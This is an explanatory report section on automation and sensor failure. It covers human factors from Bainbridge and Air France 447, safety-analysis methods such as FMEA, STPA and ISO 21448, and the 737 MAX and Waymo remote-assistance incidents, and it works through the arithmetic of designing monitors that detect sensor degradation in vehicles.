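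Many earlier surveys questioned people who had recently bought new cars. For *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), the AAA Foundation surveyed 3,466 drivers, including people with used, rented or borrowed cars, who may never have heard a dealer explain the system. The foundation recruited its respondents through a crowdsourcing website, so the results do not give national rates.

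*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that malfunction was the concern U.S. drivers reported most often at every level of automation. But a person can worry that a car will malfunction without knowing that low sun or a dirty lens might be the cause. *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026) describes a further survey of public understanding that the foundation began in early 2026. The survey runs until mid-2027 and may become a regular one.

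### Why the person monitoring is least prepared

Even a driver who knows the limits may struggle to act on them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, using examples from industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate, often including abnormal conditions. People must therefore handle the hardest part of the job without the practice that the easy parts used to give them. Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

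One cause is loss of skill. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An operator who has only watched for months may have become inexperienced again. If the process swings after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or their own corrections are too large. The extra corrections also add to their workload while they are trying to find the problem.

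The person also lacks an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who receives a late alert may have only a second or two to do the same.

Paying closer attention does not help much. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to monitor the display, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. In the crashes behind NHTSA's low-visibility investigation of Tesla, the drivers had to notice the failure.

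Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a slow puncture pulls a car to the right, and the lane-keeping software steers a little further left each minute to cancel the pull. The car stays in the middle of its lane until the software reaches its steering limit and disengages. After several minutes in which nothing seemed to change, the driver takes over a car that pulls hard to the right. For this reason, Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

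Researchers call it automation surprise when a system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect, as when a driver waits for the car to brake for a deer and it doesn't. The surprise delays the user's response, because they first have to work out whether the system, the instruments or their own expectation is wrong.

Mode confusion, in which a person thinks the system is in one state when it is in another, is a common cause of such surprises. In the study by Momen and colleagues, an experimenter asked a driver to turn Autopilot back on, and the driver replied that they had thought it was on. The front passenger had believed Autopilot was steering through a twisty stretch of road. A driver who makes this mistake may wait for the system to steer when it is off.

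Drivers can misunderstand what a system is doing even when a display shows its status. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes and asked whether its features were active. Almost everyone understood the display when the car had detected a vehicle ahead. Most struggled when the vehicle ahead was still beyond the sensors' range, even if they had received a short introduction to the icons. Most of those without the introduction also had difficulty telling when lane centring was inactive. Many of those with the introduction could tell, but they often couldn't explain why the feature had stopped, so they could not have predicted when it would stop again.

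### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation authority BEA, reconstructs the flight from the aircraft's recorders. Shortly after 02:00 UTC, the aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit, with the less experienced one flying.

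An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, tubes that face the oncoming air. The faster the aircraft flies, the more the pressure in the tube exceeds that of the surrounding air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, so this difference shrank and the indicated speed fell sharply although the aircraft had not slowed. In BEA's example for similar conditions, a correct reading of 272 knots drops to 97 knots, and the altimeter reads about 300 feet too low.

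The computers detected the inconsistent speeds almost at once. They disconnected the autopilot, with a light and a loud alarm, and then the automatic control of engine thrust. They also changed the flight-control law, the rules that turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law, the A330 will not stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. A stall occurs when air meets the wing at too steep an angle and the wing loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The alternate law that took over had no such protection, only a stall warning.

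| Time | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects | Co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | Climbing, with false speeds on the displays | Other co-pilot: "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:51 | Continuous stall warning begins | Flying co-pilot selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots | Nose-up inputs continue |
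| About 2:11:42 | Falling at about 10,000 feet per minute; stall warning soon stops | Captain returns |
| 2:14:28 | Hits the sea | |

The sensor failure lasted about a minute. BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had a "simple" loss of airspeed readings. The recorders captured what the pilots said and did but not what they believed, so BEA hedged many of its explanations.

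The first large nose-up input may have been a startled response to the false drop in altitude. The co-pilot also moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost to its stops, and the aircraft rocked. He had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, and alternate law changed how the aircraft responded in roll. His inputs were much like the overshooting Bainbridge described in operators who take over without recent practice.

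A cockpit screen listed the consequences of the failure, including the loss of the autopilot and some protections, but no message indicated that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. The screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led a pilot to think that the danger was flying too fast. The co-pilots worked out within about eleven seconds that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which covers how to set the aircraft's pitch and thrust. They had practised it in a simulator some months earlier, but the simulated fault produced no messages on the screen. The many messages on the real flight may have made the problem look like several failures at once. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea to remedies such as training and procedures, which can also add to the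 problem they are meant to solve.

The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows a pilot where to steer, also made matters worse. It vanished when the speed readings disagreed and returned by itself when enough of them matched. BEA thought that its return made it look trustworthy. Just before the long stall warning, it was indicating that the pilot should raise the nose slightly.

The stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. They may not have registered it because an altitude alert had been sounding for much of the time since the autopilot disconnected. The flying co-pilot may also have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which was true under normal law. His colleague had read out the change to alternate law, but BEA doubted that the flying co-pilot fully understood what it meant. If so, this was mode confusion about a change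 that the aircraft had displayed. He later cut the thrust to idle and said he had the impression of speed, so he may have mistaken the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign of excessive speed.

The warning's design could also mislead the crew. Below an indicated 60 knots, the computers treated the angle measurements as invalid and silenced the warning. It therefore stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall, around the time the captain came back. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, as he should have, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Anyone who took silence to mean the aircraft was safe could have thought that lowering the nose caused the stall.

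The autopilot's failure was obvious, as Bainbridge recommended, and that was enough to make the crew take control. To recover, they also needed to know what had caused the disconnection, which protections they had lost and which instruments they could still trust. BEA did not think the way they reacted was unique to this crew. In earlier incidents in which A330 and A340 aircraft lost airspeed readings at cruising altitude, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. Those incidents ended safely, and the designers continued to assume that pilots would quickly diagnose the fault.

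## How do designers learn how their system fails, and what do they miss?

Designers also have a mental model of their system, and like a driver's, it can be wrong about conditions they have never seen. Engineers have several methods for correcting this model, and a knee-high robot that carries groceries along pavements can illustrate them all. A lidar on the robot's lid measures distances by timing the echoes of laser pulses, and its cameras face forward. When the robot's software has low confidence in a decision, it can request help from a remote assistant, a person who sees the robot's data on a screen. One morning a wet leaf sticks to the lidar's window and covers 40 degrees of its view.

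When a leaf covers part of a lidar, the pulses that hit it bounce back almost immediately. Many lidars discard echoes from that close because they usually come from the sensor's own housing. The software then receives no echoes from the covered sector, just as it would if nothing were within range there.

### Going through the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a bottom-up method that examines the effects of each possible failure, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Engineers list the parts, write down every way each part could fail, and trace what each failure would do to the whole robot. In many versions they also score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. With invented scores, part of the robot's table might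 look like this:

| Lidar failure | What the software receives | What the robot does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable breaks | Nothing | Stops and reports a fault | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 |
| Spinning mirror jams | Echoes from one direction only | Stops after a check on the mirror's speed | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
| Leaf covers 40 degrees | No echoes from that sector | Drives on as if the sector were empty | 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 |

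FMEA suits sensor failures well, including drift and stuck values, but it only covers failures that someone thinks to list. If the table contains only "lidar stops working", the engineers will conclude that the robot stops safely and never consider the leaf. FMEA also treats each failure separately. With a fault tree, engineers start from an outcome such as "robot hits pedestrian" and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. This could reveal that a leaf is much more dangerous when low sun is dazzling the cameras.

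### Following the instructions and feedback

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of work by the engineer Nancy Leveson at MIT, examines how the parts and people control one another. It has four steps:

1. The engineers name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured pedestrian, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the robot moving towards a person when it is too close to stop.
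2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. The assistant instructs the driving software, the software instructs the motors, and data from the lidar and cameras flow back to both.
3. They ask how each instruction could be unsafe. The assistant might not send it, might send it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or might let it run for too long or too short a time.
4. They look for reasons why each of these could happen.

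Suppose the robot stops at a kerb and asks the assistant whether to cross. The assistant's screen shows a map drawn from lidar data. The sector blocked by the leaf looks empty, so the assistant tells the robot to go. The assistant has read the map correctly and the software has carried out the instruction correctly, but a cyclist is approaching in the blocked sector. Engineers doing an FMEA might have given the leaf a lower severity score because a person checks every crossing, without noticing that this person relies on the same lidar.

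STPA is therefore better at finding misunderstandings between people and machines, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are. Its findings also depend on the diagram engineers draw. If the diagram shows one robot and one assistant, the engineers have no reason to ask what happens when many robots need the assistant at once.

### Looking for hazards without a fault

The robot's lidar can also give misleading readings when it is clean and working. Steam from a street grating can return echoes as if it were solid, and a glass door can let most of the pulses through. For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by gaps in the specification or limits in performance. The goal of ISO 21448 is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes the standard's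 definition of SOTIF as the "absence of unreasonable risk resulting from hazardous behaviours" caused by these gaps or limits.

Engineers begin with what the vehicle is supposed to do and ask whether that would be safe even if the vehicle did it perfectly. They then consider deviations from that behavior, which *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes generating with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For the robot, "no braking" leads to a collision with a pedestrian behind a glass door, and "more braking" leads to a sudden stop in front of a cyclist when the robot meets steam. Engineers next look for the conditions that trigger each deviation, and they can combine the methods to do so. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper, uses STPA to find such triggers.

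This analysis can find out-of-distribution inputs and rare events that FMEA has no row for. Under the standard, engineers should also look for hazardous situations that nobody has yet identified, but guide words help only with behaviour and conditions that the team can imagine. The lidar covered by the leaf is working as its maker specified, so the team responsible for faults may leave the problem to the SOTIF team, which may consider a covered sensor a fault and leave it to the fault team.

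### Causing the failure on purpose

In fault injection, engineers introduce a failure and compare the result with a normal run. They could stick a leaf on a real robot, or delete 40 degrees of echoes from recorded or simulated lidar data. Simulation lets them repeat the test thousands of times. If they tried gaps from 5 to 90 degrees wide, each with a child stepping out where the lidar can't see, they might find that the robot copes with gaps under 20 degrees, because its own movement soon brings the child into view, and that it reports a fault above 60 degrees. They might also find that it fails silently between those widths, including at the 40 degrees the leaf blocks.

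Engineers also have to choose where to insert the fault. Deleting the child from the software's list of obstacles is simpler than altering the lidar data, and it still tests how the robot moves when it has missed someone. But the test would miss the leaf's other effects, because the assistant's map would remain correct and the robot's estimate of its own position, which also uses the lidar, would be unaffected.

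Simulators can also oversimplify sensor failures. A real wet leaf on a sensor scatters some light and slides around, while a simulated one may just remove data. In *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020), 85% of 82 robotics developers said they had used simulation for testing, and 60% of those had used it in automated tests. But practitioners surveyed for *Robotics Software Engineering* (2020), a study of service robots, stressed the need for real-world tests because simulations are inaccurate.

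| Method | What it can find on the robot | What tends to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A covered, jammed or drifting lidar | Combinations of failures, and hazards with every part working |
| STPA | An assistant misled by the same lidar | Interactions missing from the diagram |
| ISO 21448 analysis | Steam, glass doors, unusual scenes | Conditions that nobody imagines |
| Fault injection and simulation | The size of gap at which the robot fails silently | Faults nobody injects, and effects the simulator leaves out |
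| Field incidents | Events that nobody predicted | Near misses that nobody records, and events that haven't happened yet |

### How robot engineers work in practice

Robot makers do not seem to use these methods very systematically. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of robot testing, found that testing is often ad hoc and relies heavily on expert experience. Most tests cover the whole robot, and tests of individual parts or of how they work together are rare. A team that tests this way might send the robot down a street many times and record whether it arrives, without ever feeding the lidar software a scan with a missing sector. *Robotics Software Engineering* found that practitioners considered robustness and validation the field's main challenges, even though testing was one of their most common ways of ensuring quality.

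Relying on experience works only if designers consult the person who has it. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) draws on its authors' own deployments and on interviews with six experts. The authors found that some failures were unavoidable, but that they would have had far fewer if each of them had known beforehand what their teammates knew. They often traced failures to how they had prepared the project. A small group reflecting on its own work can't show how common the problem is, but a checklist is an easy way to get known failures, such as the leaf, into the FMEA table.

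### The Boeing 737 MAX

When a system relies on a person to deal with its failures, designers have to predict how the person will behave as well as how the machine will. Boeing's predictions about pilots shaped the design of the 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A vane on the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. When the reading was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

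The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight, according to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. If that vane gave a false high reading, MCAS would keep lowering the nose. Such failures were known, and the report cites Bloomberg's count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged these sensors on American aircraft.

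On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left vane reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS began to act after the crew retracted the flaps, and it lowered the nose more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered each movement but did not fully counter the last few, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after its left vane read 59 degrees higher than the right, killing 157 people.

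Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate wrongly and had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator. But its engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of giving MCAS a false vane reading, which is the same shortcut as deleting a child from the robot's obstacle list instead of covering its lidar. The pilots in the simulator saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls become heavier and saw the nose drop. In real flight, the faulty vane also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, none of which Boeing simulated.

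Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill, would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls, and would follow memorised procedures. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The assumptions helped determine how many vanes MCAS used because, according to the House committee, a "major" rating was too low to require redundant features such as a second sensor.

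Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, the time FAA guidance presumed for a runaway stabiliser. The committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, one Boeing pilot took about four seconds with a colleague's help, while another took more than ten and found the condition "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would not recognise the problem quickly enough. Two pilots are a tiny sample, but the slower response was a good reason to test more. Boeing mentioned that response six times in internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. An international panel of aviation regulators later found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

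In December 2015 an engineer also asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor vane. The following March, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and let it act at lower speeds. When an engineer asked in June what would happen with a faulty reading, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a meeting a week later concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would be reacting to the failure and that Boeing didn't need to redesign MCAS. So the engineers had thought of the fault and at least one of its other effects, but they treated that effect as a reason not to worry. Boeing told the committee that its experts had judged that crews could manage the condition with well-understood techniques.

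The assumption had some basis. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault and landed safely after turning off the electric trim, the expected remedy. However, they turned it off only after several automatic trim movements, and the captain turned it back on once. The remedy may also not be enough if it comes late. The Ethiopian crew apparently turned off the electric trim too, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS made its last movement.

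The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a failure account for every alert that could accompany it. It also compared the crews' difficulties with those on Air France 447 and called for displays that help pilots find the most urgent action. Indonesia's investigators called the assumptions about how crews would respond "incorrect", according to AirlineRatings in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The revised MCAS demands much less of pilots' reactions. In a statement on the Indonesian findings, Boeing said that it acts only if both vanes agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column.

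### When every car asks for help at once

Designers can also predict correctly how one machine and one person will work together and still be wrong about a thousand machines. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

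The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for an assistant.

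A fleet of delivery robots can illustrate the reason for the delay. Suppose four assistants each take a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer four a minute. Normally each robot asks for help once every five hours. Then wet snow covers the lidars, and each robot asks once for every 20 minutes it spends moving.

| Robots in the fleet | Moving | Stopped | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
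| 50 | About 47 | About 3 | Just over 1 minute |
| 100 | About 80 | About 20 | About 5 minutes |
| 200 | About 80 | About 120 | About 30 minutes |

Eighty moving robots produce four requests a minute, which is all the assistants can handle. Any more robots make the queue longer. A company that had operated only 50 robots in snow would conclude from experience that its safeguard worked, and it would be right until the fleet grew. Each robot still behaves sensibly, because waiting for an answer is safer for it than guessing. The queue grows because a single cause, such as snow, makes all the robots request help at once, much as low sun dazzles two cameras mounted side by side.

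A similar problem affected Waymo's hotline for emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes 31 calls by emergency dispatchers between roughly 3 and 8 pm. One member of staff was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews responding to two emergencies, including the substation fire. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks 42 is an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency.

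Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". That description fits the queue of requests for remote help, although the software also determined how often the cars sent them. Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the incident shows why the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. A car that stops in an active lane to wait for remote help may not meet that standard.

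Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company disclosed at a March 2026 hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars, as the county's transportation authority notes in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. Without that ratio, outsiders can't calculate when the next queue would form. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them, which would be a form of citywide fault injection.

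### Flooded roads and heavy smoke

Two recalls in 2026 each began when one empty car encountered a hazard while, as far as the filings show, all its sensors were working. Waymo described the first in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described the second in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), both filed with NHTSA.

| | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
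| Incident | 20 April, flooded road with a 40 mph limit | 20 June, fire scene hidden by heavy smoke |
| What the car did | Detected possible flood water, slowed and drove on | Entered the scene, braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped |
| Stated defect | May slow but not stop on higher-speed roads | May not detect and respond to heavy smoke |
| Vehicles recalled | 3,791 | 105 |
| First measure | Limits on driving where and when floods are likely | Extra steps to avoid active fire scenes |
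| Software update | None when Waymo filed in May | Released on 15 July |

Waymo's car detected the water but responded wrongly, so a test that only checked detection would have passed the car. The flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026). Zoox's defect began with detection, and its software needed to recognise smoke better before it could respond. An FMEA would probably have missed both problems because no part broke. An ISO 21448 analysis could have found either if someone had listed "flood" or "smoke" and traced it from detection to the car's response.

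Waymo first narrowed its cars' operational design domain, on the day of the incident. This measure relies on weather information and maps to predict where the water will be, so it would not help in an unexpected flood. Zoox changed its software within a month. Neither company filled in the part of the form that describes the cause, so other designers can learn from the filings what went wrong but not why.

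Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but that is weak reassurance because a fleet of 105 cars will rarely encounter a fire. According to its filing, firefighters closed off the scene with cones only after the car had reversed away under remote guidance. If the designers expected emergency crews to mark a scene before a car arrived, they made another assumption about people. A week earlier, the top US vehicle-safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

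A single defect can also involve both kinds of failure. In July 2026, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) because its cars might enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It attributed this to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better recognition alone would not prevent cases where a car detects the zone but still gives priority to avoiding another hazard.

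## Can a system tell that it is impaired, and say so in time?

A car that drives into heavy smoke or fog can avoid much of the danger if it detects that its view has become unreliable and then slows down or warns the person in the driver's seat. Its degradation monitor has to detect this from imperfect evidence, often the same sensor data that may be at fault. Designers can build the monitor in several ways, but they must always decide how much evidence should trigger a warning.

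### Checking the sensors

The simplest monitors test each sensor by itself. They check that data arrive on time, that the values are possible, and that the values don't change faster than the machine's movement allows. For a camera, software can count saturated pixels, which are those at maximum brightness. Suppose 1% of pixels are saturated in an ordinary daytime picture and 20% are when low sun shines into the lens. A limit of 10% would separate the two. Fog is harder to detect because it lowers contrast without saturating any pixels. A test for low contrast would catch it, but could also give a false alarm when a clean camera faces a snow-covered field.

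A cross-check compares a sensor with something that should agree with it. If a camera and a radar each have a typical error of 1 metre, and their errors are independent, their distance readings will typically differ by about 1.4 metres (the square root of 1² + 1²). A difference of 10 metres is seven times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. It shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is faulty. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but the vote fails when one cause affects two of the three. On an airliner, ice could block two pitot probes in the same way, and the vote would then reject the working probe.

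A camera-only car has less to compare, since low sun can dazzle several cameras at once, but its software can check each image against earlier ones. If a lorry was 60 metres ahead a moment ago and has now vanished without leaving the lane, the camera is suspect. This check could in principle have helped in the crashes where Tesla's FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, but not in those where it never detected the vehicle, because the software had no earlier record of it.

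### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Self-tests and cross-checks look for symptoms that engineers can describe beforehand. An out-of-distribution detector instead looks for any input that differs from the training data. It scores how unusual each input is and flags those that score above a threshold.

One common score is the distance between an image and the average training image, measured in units of the normal spread. Real detectors use hundreds of features that the neural network computes, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 100 with a typical spread of 20, and an average contrast of 50 with a typical spread of 10. An image full of glare has a brightness of 180 and a contrast of 20. Its squared distance from the average is

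((180 − 100) / 20)² + ((20 − 50) / 10)² = 16 + 9 = 25,

so the distance is 5. If the two features vary independently and follow bell curves, only 1% of ordinary images have a distance above 3.03. A designer who accepts that rate of false alarms would set the threshold there, and the detector would flag the glare. In practice brightness and contrast often vary together, and a fuller version of the formula, the Mahalanobis distance, corrects for that.

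Other detectors use the network's raw scores. The sun-bleached patch rated 98% open road had raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. Raw scores of 16, 12 and 11 would give the same percentages, because the conversion depends only on the differences between them. The percentages therefore discard the overall size of the scores, but if clear pictures of an open road usually produce a top score of about 16, a top score of 6 is a reason for suspicion. The energy score keeps this information by adding up the exponentials of the raw scores and taking the logarithm. Ignoring the minus sign in the usual definition, the result is about 6.02 for the bleached patch and 16.02 for a clear picture with scores of 16, 12 and 11, so a threshold of 10 would separate them.

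Both methods depend on the network they are meant to check. If the network has learned to ignore whatever distinguishes a hidden vehicle from an empty road, its features and raw scores may look ordinary too, and the detector will then accept the image as normal.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean likely to fail

How closely a scene resembles the training data does not always predict whether a car will handle it correctly. The car may brake correctly for a lorry covered in pink balloons even if the training data contained nothing like it, and it may easily miss a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road even if many training pictures look similar.

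Suppose a car meets 10,000 scenes, of which 200 are unfamiliar. It fails in 10% of the unfamiliar scenes, or 20, and in 0.5% of the 9,800 familiar ones, or 49. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would catch only 20 of the 69 failures, or 29%, and would also flag 180 scenes that the car could handle. The flag is still useful because failure is 20 times as likely in unfamiliar scenes, but most failures happen in familiar ones.

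Engineers can instead try to predict failure directly, by running the driving software on recorded scenes for which they know the right answer, marking each result as a success or a failure, and training a second model to predict which it will be. This model can take into account what the car is doing, such as its speed, as well as the camera image. Suppose glare cuts the distance at which a car detects a stationary vehicle to 50 metres, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), it needs 35 metres to stop and avoids the crash. At 30 metres per second, it needs about 71 metres and hits the vehicle. The sensor is equally impaired in both cases, but only the faster car needs to warn its driver.

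NHTSA has asked Tesla for data that would allow this sort of calculation. It requested the maximum distances at which FSD's hardware can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, or comparable test data if Tesla doesn't have those figures.

Training a failure predictor requires examples of failure, and a good driving system produces few. Engineers can create more with simulation and fault injection, but the predictor may then learn to recognize simulated glare, which can differ from real glare. Because the predictor is also a learned system, it can be wrong with high confidence about an anomaly missing from its training data.

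### Why most warnings can be false

Impairment is rare in ordinary driving, and this makes even an accurate monitor produce many false alarms. Suppose a car's sensing is impaired in 1 minute out of every 1,000. The monitor catches 95% of the impaired minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. Over 100,000 minutes of driving, the results are:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
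| Impaired minutes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Healthy minutes | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 warnings, or about 9%, are true. The driver gets a warning about every hour and a half. People who receive so many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones.

In general, if *p* is the share of minutes that are impaired, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of healthy minutes that it flags, the proportion of true warnings is

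*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The share of warnings that are true depends heavily on *p*. In a foggy week when sensing is impaired in 1 minute out of 10, the same monitor's warnings are true 91% of the time. A designer can use this by having the monitor also consider other information, such as the weather forecast or the position of the sun, and warn on weaker evidence from the camera when fog or glare is likely.

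It also means that laboratory results can look far better than results on the road. Suppose engineers test the monitor on 1,000 impaired pictures and 1,000 healthy ones. It correctly flags 950 of the impaired pictures and wrongly flags 10 of the healthy ones, so 99% of its warnings are true. In ordinary driving, only 9% of the same monitor's warnings are true. Readers need to know how many of the test pictures were impaired to interpret the result.

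### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more impaired minutes and warns later about those it catches. For example, suppose the monitor's score averages 0 in healthy minutes and 3.97 in impaired ones, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A threshold of 2.33 then gives the 95% and 1% above.

Suppose also that on one drive glare builds gradually and the score rises from 0 by 0.2 every second. After 16 seconds the camera can no longer detect the vehicle ahead.

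| Threshold | False warnings per 100,000 minutes | Impaired minutes missed, out of 100 | Warnings that are true | When the warning comes as glare builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 4,995 | 1 | 2% | 7.8 seconds before the camera loses the vehicle |
| 2.33 | 999 | 5 | 9% | 4.4 seconds before |
| 3.09 | 100 | 19 | 45% | 0.5 seconds before |
| 3.72 | 10 | 40 | 86% | 2.6 seconds after |

Moving from the second threshold to the third cuts false warnings by 90%, but the monitor misses almost four times as many impaired minutes, and the driver in the glare loses nearly four seconds of warning. An engineer who looked only at complaints about needless alerts would probably consider the change a success.

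Designers can also reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious readings in a row before the monitor issues a warning. This filters out brief disturbances, such as the flash of a reflection, but delays the warning. If the monitor takes one reading a second and requires three, the warning comes two seconds later than it would after a single reading, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time. Requiring repeated readings also does little to prevent false alarms when the cause persists, as when the car drives past snow-covered fields for several minutes.

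A better score can reduce both missed impairments and false warnings. If the average score in impaired minutes were 5 instead of 3.97, a threshold of 3.09 would miss only 3 of every 100 impaired minutes and still produce 100 false warnings. An independent sensor can improve the score because its readings can conflict with a camera image of an empty road.

A designer can also attach different responses to different thresholds. At a low score the car might leave a longer gap without alerting anyone, and at a higher one it might sound a chime and slow down. A false alarm at the first stage then slows the trip slightly without annoying the driver. Braking hard on weak evidence is riskier, because a driver following closely may not react in time.

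### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's files on Tesla's FSD give an unusually detailed account of a monitor that may have performed inadequately on the road. The agency opened its investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

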